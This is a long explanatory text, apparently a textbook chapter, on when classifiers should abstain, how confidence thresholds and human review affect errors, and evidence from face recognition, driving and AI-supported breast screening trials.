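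The other candidate was the threshold. In the test, raising it from 0.80 to 0.85 required no new software, cut false positives for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2%, and lowered the share of people found by only 1.6 points. Most of the disparity was therefore avoidable for clear photographs. The Home Office had reason to look for a remedy early, since its own tests in 2022 had found more false positives for women and uneven results across racial groups. We won't know whether most of the disparity is also avoidable for blurred pictures from security cameras until someone tests both algorithms on them.

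The choice of threshold still matters when the software improves. CaraComp cites a finding that the best-performing face recognition system of March 2025 had a false-positive rate 358 times higher for West African women over 65 than for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. Both groups can have very low rates even when the ratio between them is large, so engineers also need to look at the number of people affected.

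The replacement was not yet in general use in late 2026. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia results set out a plan to test it in operation in early 2026 and promised to monitor its accuracy and fairness in use. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced that forces would be able to introduce the algorithm "from next year". It also set out plans to require independent bias tests for such technology and to create a watchdog that could seek a court order against forces that break the rules.

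## Declining to answer

Engineers can let a classifier abstain, or decline to answer. For example, a bird identification app can show "not sure". Abstention reduces errors only if the system can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong, and it improves safety only if whatever happens after the system abstains is safe.

### When abstaining costs less than guessing

C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that recognise written characters, set out the basic rule in papers from 1957 and 1970. Let a right answer cost 0, an error 1 and an abstention d. If the likeliest class has probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the system should answer only if

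1 − p ≤ d, which means p ≥ 1 − d.

If an abstention is a tenth as bad as an error (d = 0.1), the system should answer only when p, the probability of the most likely class, is at least 0.9. It should abstain at the junction, where temperature scaling lowered the confidence in "pedestrian" to 0.70. With two classes, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so abstaining is never better than answering if d is above 0.5.

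When some errors are worse than others, the system calculates the expected loss for each possible answer and abstains if even the lowest exceeds d, the loss from abstaining. For example, an app might calculate that a mushroom is edible with probability 0.95 and deadly otherwise. If calling a deadly mushroom edible has a loss of 100, the answer "edible" has an expected loss of 5. If throwing away an edible one has a loss of 2, the answer "deadly" has an expected loss of 1.9. If abstaining has a loss of 1, the app should abstain, even though it is 95% sure the mushroom is edible.

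Once the sensor has recorded the input, a classifier can avoid irreducible error only by abstaining. In the earlier example, where 20% of images were unclear, the best possible classifier got 6% wrong. If it abstains on the unclear images, it answers the other 80% without errors. Abstaining on the right images requires well-calibrated probabilities, because an overconfident classifier will answer too often.

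### Risk and coverage

For a classifier that can abstain, coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs. If a classifier makes 80 errors on 1,000 inputs, and abstaining on the 200 inputs with the lowest confidence removes 60 of them, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 20/800, or 2.5%. Abstaining on 200 inputs at random would remove only about 16 errors and leave the selective risk at about 8%.

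Of the 200 answers the system withheld, 140 were right and 60 (30%) were wrong. Withholding them is therefore worthwhile if an abstention does less than 0.3 times as much harm as an error. Repeating the calculation at every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve, from which engineers can pick a suitable point.

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) measured such a curve for a ResNet-18 on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs. The two scores were the top softmax value and the distance between a photograph's features and the average features of its predicted class.

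| Coverage | Errors left, softmax score | Selective risk | Errors left, feature distance | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 708 | 7.1% | 708 | 7.1% |
| 90% | 283 | 3.1% | 461 | 5.1% |
| 80% | 98 | 1.2% | 269 | 3.4% |
| 70% | 43 | 0.6% | 157 | 2.2% |
| 50% | 8 | 0.2% | 48 | 1.0% |

With the softmax score, the first 1,000 abstentions removed 425 errors. Lowering coverage from 70% to 50% took 2,000 abstentions and removed only 35 errors, which would be worthwhile only if an abstention did less than 2% as much harm as an error. These figures come from one network, trained once and tested on photographs like those it learned from.

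### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold that keeps the error rate at 5% on a few hundred labelled images may not do so on new images, because engineers who try many thresholds tend to pick one that did well partly by luck. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) found that when thresholds were chosen this way using 200 labelled examples of artificial data, the error rate on new data exceeded the 5% limit in 49% to 73% of trials.

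The remedy is to require an upper bound on the error rate, not just the observed rate, to stay below the limit. The calculation is simplest when the answered images contain no errors. If the true error rate were α, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent images would be (1 − α)^n. With α at 5%, this chance drops below 5% at n = 59, so 59 answers without an error show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%. Each error raises the number of answers required.

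Testing many thresholds calls for a stricter standard, because one of them may pass by luck. Gogulapati tested 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, and divided the permitted 5% chance of a mistake among them. That raises the minimum from 59 images to 171. With 250 labelled images, using the softmax score could still guarantee an error rate below 5% while the classifier answered 71% of the test photographs. With 1,000 labelled images, the classifier answered 85%, and 2.1% of those answers were wrong. Using the feature distance required more than 500 labelled images to guarantee an error rate below 5%.

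Geifman and El-Yaniv popularized this approach for deep networks in 2017. On ImageNet, they guaranteed with 99.9% probability a top-5 error rate of at most 2% while answering almost 60% of the test photographs. Top-5 error is an easier measure that counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the model's five best guesses.

A guarantee can also leave a system answering too few inputs to be useful. In Zhou and Wang's artificial data, the certified thresholds never exceeded the 5% limit, but they allowed answers on fewer than 1% of inputs. Few answers can be certified when a detector is poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

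### Training a network to reject

The softmax score was not designed to predict errors, so researchers have tried training networks to do this directly. SelectiveNet, from 2019, is the best-known example. Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, describe its three output layers, or heads, which share the rest of the network. One names the class. The second produces a number g between 0 and 1 that indicates whether to answer. The main part of the training loss is

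Σ g(x) × loss(x) / Σ g(x) + λ × penalty for missing the target coverage.

Lowering g for a difficult image reduces that image's influence on the first term. Without the penalty, the network could reach a low loss by rejecting everything except the easiest images. The third head learns to classify all the images, so the shared layers keep learning from rejected ones. Engineers discard the third head after training.

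The weakness is that g learns from errors on the training images, and a large network may classify nearly all of those correctly, leaving few errors to learn from. Mishra and colleagues show cases in which SelectiveNet accepted a wrong answer even though its own softmax scores were nearly tied. Earlier work that they cite found it better to train SelectiveNet as designed, then ignore g and use the softmax score. Their own method adds a training term that pulls g towards the softmax score, and they report better results than SelectiveNet on three image datasets.

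### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

In the idealised case used earlier, the classifier labelled a rider on a horse as a cyclist with a confidence of 0.9997, although the rider's measurement of 5 was 3 standard deviations above the cyclists' average of 2. If the system rejects anything more than 2.6 standard deviations from the average of its predicted class, it rejects this rider but only about 1% of real cyclists.

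Real networks have hundreds of features, so a common version uses the Mahalanobis distance,

distance² = (f − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_k),

where f is the list of features, μ_k is the average for class k, and Σ records how much the features vary and how they vary together. Other methods measure the distance to the nearest training images. Both fail if the network's features don't register what makes the object different, as when a wheelchair produces nearly the same features as a bicycle.

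Distance is much less useful for catching ordinary mistakes. The classifier would label a pedestrian with a measurement of 1.5 as a cyclist, and the distance test would not flag the error because 1.5 is only half a standard deviation from the average cyclist. The softmax confidence of 0.73 is a better warning. A system that must handle both problems therefore needs both kinds of score.

### Returning several possible classes

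A system that can't settle on one class can return a short list instead. Conformal prediction builds lists that contain the right class with a chosen probability. To reach 90% with 99 labelled images that the model did not see in training, engineers follow three steps:

1. For each image, they record 1 minus the score of the correct class.
2. They sort the 99 values and call the 90th smallest q.
3. For each new image, the system returns every class with a score of at least 1 − q.

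With n images and a permitted failure rate of α, q is the value at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, in the sorted list. If q is 0.8, the system returns every class that scores at least 0.2. At the junction, the scores after temperature scaling were 0.70, 0.27 and 0.02, so it would return "pedestrian or cyclist".

The method works even if the scores are badly calibrated. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its value is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than q, in which case the list contains the right class. This argument assumes exchangeability, which means that any of the 100 images could equally well have been the new one. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes an extension, conformal risk control, that limits the average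 of other kinds of loss under the same assumption. An engineer could use it to limit the share of pedestrians that a detector misses.

*Estimation of Confidence Bounds in Binary Classification* (Iversen, Duan and Hagelskjær, 2026) points out that the guarantee holds on average, not for each input. If 80% of objects are vehicles, the lists could contain the right class for 98% of vehicles and only 58% of other objects, and the overall figure would still be 90%.

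With only two classes, a list containing both amounts to abstaining. Such a list is never wrong, so all the failures fall on the single answers, which can be wrong more than 10% of the time under a 90% guarantee. If half the lists contain both classes, up to 20% of the single answers could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

### Giving a broader answer

A classifier can also move up a hierarchy of classes until one meets its confidence threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the classifier gives Forster's tern 0.50, the common tern 0.45 and a pipit 0.05. No species reaches the threshold, but the two terns together reach 0.95, so it reports "tern". This method gives up some detail to answer more inputs. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) cites recent work on it.

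Backing off to a broader class name should suit strong classifiers, because they mostly confuse similar classes and the broader name would be right in many of those cases. It can't help when the model is confident in the wrong branch of the class hierarchy.

The broader name also has to be useful. "Tern" may satisfy a birdwatcher, but knowing a mushroom's genus isn't enough to judge whether it is safe to eat if the genus contains both edible and deadly species. At the junction, "person on the road" has a probability of 0.97, which is enough to decide to brake but not to predict the person's path.

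### What separates real systems from the ideal

An ideal system would withhold all its wrong answers before any right one. If its accuracy without abstention is a, its best possible accuracy at coverage c is

1 if c ≤ a, and a / c if c > a.

The classifier with 80 errors in 1,000 has a = 0.92, so it could ideally answer 80% of inputs without any errors. Its actual accuracy at that coverage was 97.5%, which leaves a gap of 2.5 percentage points. Rabanser and Papernot trace such gaps to five sources:

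- Some inputs don't determine the right class.
- The model is too simple for the task.
- The score ranks some wrong answers above right ones.
- The engineers have too few labelled examples to choose the threshold precisely.
- Training was imperfect, or conditions have changed since.

They tested the sources one at a time. On artificial data made of two overlapping crescents of points, the gap widened with more overlap and with simpler models. On photographs, the gap was wider for images on which human labellers disagreed more, and narrower for larger networks. The sources interact, so the analysis can't always attribute a given part of the gap to one of them. For example, a larger network may be more accurate and also rank its answers better.

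Temperature scaling made the confidence scores on CIFAR-100 much more accurate but left the gap almost unchanged. At a fixed coverage, the scores matter only for deciding which answers rank lowest, and temperature scaling hardly changes the order. It can change the order only when there are three or more classes, and then only occasionally. In one of Rabanser and Papernot's examples, two images have top scores of 0.58 and 0.51, which become 0.41 and 0.43 at a temperature of 3, reversing their order.

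Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most, because it changes the order in which images are ranked. One network may give two images the same score, while the other four agree on the first image and disagree on the second. The average then ranks the second image lower.

Maganti (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, using a model that marks blood vessels in retinal photographs pixel by pixel. Temperature scaling did not improve the choice of pixels to pass to a person. Comparing the model's answers for six flipped or rotated copies of each image worked much better. When the system withheld its answers for the 25% of pixels where those answers differed most, the error rate on the rest fell by about 80%.

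Engineers can test whether a classifier's confidence score leaves room for improvement. Rabanser and Papernot trained a small second network to predict, from the classifier's features, whether each answer was wrong. On CIFAR-10 it predicted errors only slightly better than the confidence score did, but on CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs it did clearly better. In those two datasets, the features contained signs of error that the confidence score did not reflect.

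Doku proves a condition that allows a simpler check. Raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if, and only if, the answers in every confidence band are on average no more accurate than the answers above that band. If labelled examples show that answers scored 0.8 to 0.9 are right more often than those above 0.9, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 will discard the better answers and lower accuracy.

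### Confident errors

Declining to answer when the score is low can't remove an error that has one of the highest scores. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, looked for information about such errors that the softmax score omits. The Vision Transformer they studied represents each image with 768 features, which the softmax score reduces to one number. For any given image, small changes to the features in 767 of the 768 directions barely affect the score.

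Their method, CANARY, uses some of the remaining information without retraining the classifier:

1. It removes the 512 directions in which the training images' features vary most, because these mostly repeat what the softmax score already captures.
2. In what is left, it measures the distance to the 100th nearest training image of the predicted class, counting only images that the model classified correctly.
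3. It converts this distance and the softmax score to a common scale by comparing each with the values for correctly classified images.
4. It combines the two, giving the softmax score 70% to 95% of the weight, depending on the network.

Shin and Kim tested CANARY and 19 other scores on five networks, each under 77 changed conditions. These were 15 kinds of image damage, such as blur and noise, each at five strengths, plus ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. The table gives the average chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, which would be 0.5 for random scores.

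| Network | Softmax score | Nearest-neighbour distance | CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer (ViT-B/16) | 0.854 | 0.494 | 0.855 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.853 | 0.525 | 0.858 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.832 | 0.684 | 0.841 |

CANARY matched or beat the softmax score in 382 of the 385 combinations, measured by how far the risk–coverage curve lies from the ideal. The improvement is less than one percentage point in each row of the table, so the method still misses most confident errors. It also can't detect a confident error when the image has features typical of the wrong class. For example, a common tern photographed from an unhelpful angle might have features typical of Forster's tern.

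The results help explain why adding Gogulapati's distance score to two softmax-based scores lowered the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one from 0.92 to 0.88. The distance used all the features, including those whose information the softmax score already contains. But the distance and softmax scores were only moderately correlated, so the distance probably added noise as well as repeating information.

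### When conditions change

Guarantees from labelled images apply only to new images from the same source. To test what happens when the source changes, Zhou and Wang divided artificial data into six groups that differed in difficulty and in how often errors occurred. They set thresholds so that the error rate would exceed its limit in at most 10% of trials. When all six groups appeared in both the calibration and test data, the error rate exceeded the limit in at most 1% of trials with the two tightest methods. When they chose thresholds on three groups and tested them on the other three, it exceeded the limit in 9% to 30% of trials with those methods.

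They also tested a detector of AI-generated images on pictures from seven image generators. With a threshold meant to limit errors to 20%, the error rate among accepted images was at most 2% for the two easiest generators, but 23% to 30% for Midjourney and VQDM. The guarantee covered the average over the generators in the calibration data, so it could fail when the test set contained mostly difficult ones. Overall, it failed in 6% of such trials, within the permitted 10%.

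One precaution is to calculate a threshold for each known group and use the strictest. On the artificial data, this brought the failures back within 10%, but at an error limit of 10%, coverage fell from 62% to 2%. This precaution also provides no guarantee for a group that nobody has sampled.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied the same problem in lidar detection of cars. They trained four networks on each of two driving datasets and rejected detections on which the four disagreed or had low confidence. They chose a rejection threshold in clear weather to keep wrong detections below 10% of those accepted, then used the same threshold in rain. Wrong detections made up 9% of those accepted in clear weather and 17% in rain.

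The score separated right from wrong detections as well in rain as in clear weather. The limit failed because wrong detections made up 42% of all detections in rain, compared with 33% in clear weather, and because they were spread differently over the frames. A good ranking therefore doesn't protect a fixed threshold. (The rainy recordings also came from different places and traffic, so rain may not be the cause.)

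Some thresholds still met a stricter limit of 1% after the change, but only by rejecting at least 71% of the correct detections. Even these results are tentative, because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene and aren't independent. Showing that a threshold meets the 1% limit takes at least 299 independent recordings with no wrong detections, and the larger set had only 150 recordings.

Maganti's results are more encouraging. On retinal photographs from two collections it had never seen, the model marked the vessels less accurately, but its uncertainty still separated right from wrong pixels well. However, Maganti measured only how well uncertainty ranked the pixels, and Patel and Jung's rain result shows that a fixed threshold can fail even when the ranking remains good.

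According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a guarantee under arbitrary changes in conditions requires either an assumption about the change or a system that can abstain. The Rejectron algorithm searches for classifiers that agree on the training inputs but disagree on the new ones, and abstains on inputs where they disagree. If conditions have changed a lot, it may answer few inputs.

### Unequal effects on groups

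Abstention can raise average accuracy while making a system worse for some groups. The table shows a made-up bird classifier that has learned to rely partly on the background. When a waterbird appears on land, the background lowers the classifier's confidence in right answers and raises its confidence in wrong ones.

| Group | Right if it answers all | Accuracy | Answered after abstaining | Right | Accuracy |
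|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual background (950) | 900 | 94.7% | 800 | 796 | 99.5% |
| Unusual background (50) | 20 | 40.0% | 25 | 5 | 20.0% |
| All (1,000) | 920 | 92.0% | 825 | 801 | 97.1% |

Overall accuracy rises by 5 points, but accuracy for the smaller group falls by half. The gap between the groups grows from 55 points to almost 80.

Jones and colleagues identified this effect in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). They warn that it is easy to overlook because abstention seems to be working unless someone checks each group. They found that abstention can work well when all groups start with equal accuracy, so they suggest training with Group DRO, which concentrates on the worst group, before adding abstention, as the survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) explains.

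Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, proposed a method for adjusting a trained classifier. It sets limits on both abstention and unequal treatment, and needs only unlabelled examples to meet them. But it aims to avoid disparate impact, which usually means giving one group favourable answers less often than another. Groups can receive favourable answers equally often and still have different error rates, so avoiding disparate impact doesn't remove the problem Jones and colleagues found.

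Differences in coverage matter too. In the example, the system answers 84% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one. A face-recognition gate with these rates would send people in the smaller group for a manual check far more often, even if all its answers were right. Rabanser and Papernot add that an institution could abstain strategically, citing uncertainty to avoid serving people it would rather turn away. They recommend publishing results for each group and documenting what happens to people whose cases the system declines.

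### What happens after the system declines

A photo sorter can use a strict confidence threshold because leaving a picture untagged does little harm. A self-driving car still has to choose how to drive when its software can't classify an object, since keeping the same speed is also a choice. In Tempe, Uber's software in effect abstained whenever it labelled the pedestrian "other", but it had no safe response for that label.

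A safer design withholds the object's name but keeps its position and speed, so the car can slow down while it gathers more evidence. Slowing from 44 to 30 mph cuts the braking distance from 21 metres to 10. The right response depends on the situation, since stopping in a fast lane can be more dangerous than driving on.

Rejecting a whole detection is riskier than withholding only its label. In Patel and Jung's design, the software that plans the car's path never receives a rejected detection, so rejecting a correct one leaves a real car out of the plan. A missed car can be more dangerous than a false one, so Patel and Jung call for a second target, a minimum share of real cars that must reach the planning software.

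Abstentions also tend to come in bursts. A factory camera that declines 2% of items on a normal day may decline half of them once its lens is dirty, and the fallback must be able to handle the increase. The fallback is usually a person, who may decide no better than the machine and who needs the cases in a usable form. Maganti notes that scattered uncertain pixels may be impractical for a doctor to review, while passing on whole images would include many parts that the model got right.

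## Human review

People decide the cases that a classifier declines, and they also check a system's answers, such as a gun detector's alerts, before anyone acts on them. Review reduces errors only if the wrong answers reach the reviewer and the reviewer judges them better than the system did. In breast screening, radiologists working with AI found more cancers than radiologists working without it. At a Maryland high school in 2025, staff established in two minutes that a reported gun was not a gun, but armed police still came.

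### Which errors a reviewer can catch

| What the person reviews | Errors the person can catch | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Every output | Any error | Errors the reviewer overlooks or also makes |
| Only alerts | False positives | Everything the system missed |
| Only uncertain cases | Errors with low confidence | Confident errors |
| The system at work, stepping in when necessary | Any error noticed in time | Errors that develop faster than the person responds |

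Having people check every output is thorough but expensive, and impossible with thousands of cameras. Security companies therefore show reviewers only the alerts, so reviewers can't catch guns the software misses. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports that a student injured in a 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville is suing Omnilert, which makes gun-detection software. The student alleges that the software failed to identify the gunman's weapon before the shooting started. No court has ruled on this. If the allegation is right, reviewers had no alert to check and could not have corrected the error.

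A person supervising a system as it works can in principle catch every kind of error, but must stay attentive throughout, which the operator in Tempe did not do.

Referring only uncertain cases makes the best use of a reviewer's time. In the abstention example, a classifier made 80 errors on 1,000 inputs, and 60 of them were among the 200 inputs with the lowest confidence. If reviewers are right on 90% of those 200, they make 20 errors. The classifier makes another 20 on the 800 inputs it answers, so the total falls from 80 to 40. Reviewers who were 90% right on all 1,000 inputs would make 100 errors, more than the classifier alone. The combination works because reviewers are more accurate than the classifier on the referred cases (90% versus 70%) but less accurate on the rest (90% versus 97.5%).

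Even perfect reviewers would leave the 20 confident errors in place. If reviewers were right on only 70% of the referred cases, the total would stay at 80 errors. This could happen, since images too blurry for a classifier to label correctly are often hard for people too. Engineers should therefore measure reviewers' accuracy on referred cases, not on ordinary ones.

### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold refers the inputs on which the classifier is weakest, even if the person is weaker still. Learning to defer compares the two. Let p be the probability that the classifier's top class is right, h the probability that the person would be right, and c the cost of a review as a fraction of the cost of an error. Referring the input is cheaper when (1 − h) + c < 1 − p, which means

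h − c > p.

Suppose the classifier's confidence in its top class is 0.70 on each of two images. The first shows a road user so blurred that people name it correctly 60% of the time. The second shows a cyclist from behind, whom people recognise 98% of the time. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would refer both images to a human reviewer. If an error is treated as 20 times as bad as a review, learning to defer would refer only the second.

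The difficulty is estimating h. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, use training images for which they have both the correct class and a person's answer. They add a "defer" output to the softmax, next to the ordinary classes, and train the network with the loss

−log p_y − m log p_defer,

where y is the correct class and m is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. An image that the person got right pushes up both the correct class and "defer". An image that the person got wrong pushes up only the correct class.

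Suppose that 70% of the images resembling an input show cyclists and 30% show pedestrians, and that the person is right on 90% of them. The loss is lowest when the outputs for "cyclist", "pedestrian" and "defer" are in the ratio 0.7 to 0.3 to 0.9. Dividing by their sum, 1.9, gives 0.37, 0.16 and 0.47, so the system refers the image to the person. In general, "defer" is the largest output exactly when the person's probability of being right, h, is greater than the probability of the most likely class, p.

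This requires the person's answers on a large number of images, and a hospital with 20 radiologists has 20 values of h. A less demanding version keeps the classifier as it is and measures the reviewers' accuracy on a few hundred cases of each type. If the reviewers have time for only 200 cases a day, the system can send them the 200 with the largest difference between h and p.

A person's accuracy on an image changes with the advice on the screen and with how often the person comes across a real target, but both versions also assume that it is fixed.

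### Reviewers who follow wrong advice

Reviewers often see the machine's answer before they form their own. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept that answer when their own evidence should make them doubt it. If the reviewers in the abstention example accept the classifier's answer in a random half of the 200 referred cases and judge only the other half themselves, they make 30 errors in the first half and 10 in the second. With the 20 errors in the cases that weren't referred, the total is 60 instead of 40.

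*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, the standard scale for suspicion of cancer. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but the experimenters had made up. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

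| Radiologists | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop does not measure harm in a clinic. Nearly a third of the suggestions after the first 10 were wrong, far more than with real products, and no patient depended on the result. The table also compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so part of the drop comes from losing useful help.

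*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans. On the scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers gave the rating "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Experience protected readers fully here but only partly in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, though with so few readers the difference could be chance.

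A missing alert can also mislead reviewers. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the medical term for recall) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of this effect in ordinary work is also uncertain.

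Reviewers may classify an image correctly and still act on the machine's wrong answer. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which trainee radiologists received wrong risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases where trainees had put the image in the right category, they changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the wrong estimate. Asking reviewers to label an image therefore does not guarantee that they will base their decision on that label.

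Warning people about the problem may not be enough. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with planted errors in three of six written cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it does not show whether the course helped.

### Reviewers who rarely see a real target

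People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) found the same effect among specialists. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

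This is partly reasonable, because when nearly every image is normal, an ambiguous spot is probably normal too, and a reader who demands stronger evidence raises fewer false alarms. But the readers' threshold then reflects how often cancer occurs without accounting for how much harm a missed cancer does.

If an AI filter removes most of the normal cases, targets make up a larger share of what reviewers see, and reviewers may find more of them. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* cautions that sorting examinations by risk may shift a radiologist's threshold without the radiologist noticing. In the low-risk group, this shift could cause radiologists to miss more cancers.

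Relying on AI might also erode the skill that reviewers need. Sánchez reports on a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who looked for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, during colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before their clinics introduced AI detection, and in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI in the three months afterwards. The study had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain the fall.

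### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, humans and AI together did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but better than humans alone, by 0.64 standard deviations.

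The outcome depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54 standard deviations. In one experiment on classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

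With two classes, overruling the AI either corrects an error or introduces one, so it reduces errors overall only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases in which the person overrules it. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors on 1,000 cases and a person overrules it 150 times. If the AI was wrong in 50 of those cases, the person removes 50 errors and adds 100, which raises the total to 150. A person who is better at the task than the AI can usually meet this condition, but one who is worse needs information the AI lacks or a good sense of when it fails.

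In most of these experiments, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. Hardly any divided the cases between the person and the AI in advance, as in the abstention example, so the average is weak evidence about that arrangement.

A later trial, described by Sánchez, fits the pattern. Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those with only their usual reference works, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the AI will more often outperform the person, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding a person did harm in such cases.

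### AI in breast screening

Breast screening is the best-studied exception. In many European countries, two radiologists read every mammogram, and nearly all are normal. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

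Sánchez reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, an increase of 29%. The AI group also had 44% fewer readings.

Finding more cancers is useful only if they would otherwise have done harm. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. These tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final figures in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

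| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI did not raise the interval-cancer rate by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is below 1.20, so the trial met its criterion, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a reduction. The headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* includes the words "Fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower with AI (82 against 93), but the difference could be due to chance.

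The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found at a later screening or not at all. Finding a dangerous cancer two years early may save a life, but finding one that would never have caused symptoms leads to needless treatment. The trial did not measure deaths or overtreatment, so it can't show how many of the extra cancers were of each type.

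PRAIM, a German study, was larger but not randomised. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed data from 461,818 women at 12 sites. Some of the authors worked for Vara, which makes the software. The software tagged 57% of the examinations as normal. A second feature, the safety net, covered the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first read these examinations without its help. The software showed an alert, with the suspicious region marked, only if the radiologist judged the examination unsuspicious. The radiologist could then accept or reject the alert.

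Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The share of women called back for more tests was almost the same in both groups. These figures depend on a statistical correction, because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it for examinations already tagged as normal and switched to other software for the rest, which left fewer cancers in the AI group. Without the correction, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The researchers checked their method with simulations and a placebo analysis, but the result is still weaker evidence than a randomized trial would provide.

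More than half of the additional cancers in PRAIM were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that is confined to the milk ducts and does not always become dangerous. The rate of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance.

### Why screening gained

The screening results don't contradict the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. MASAI and PRAIM compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't, and the meta-analysis also found that people do better with AI than without it. Neither screening study had a group in which the AI decided alone, so neither shows that radiologists with AI do better than the better of the two working alone.

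A calculation in PRAIM suggests that radiologists added little by reading the examinations tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read them, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and 15% fewer women would have been called back. Radiologists called back 1,905 women whose examinations were tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. After safety-net alerts, they called back 541 women, and 204 had cancer.

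The gain over two radiologists is real, partly because the software and the radiologists make different errors. The software flagged 204 cancers that a radiologist had missed, and radiologists found 20 that the software had tagged as normal. A second radiologist would probably have caught some of the 204 anyway, so that number overstates the software's contribution.

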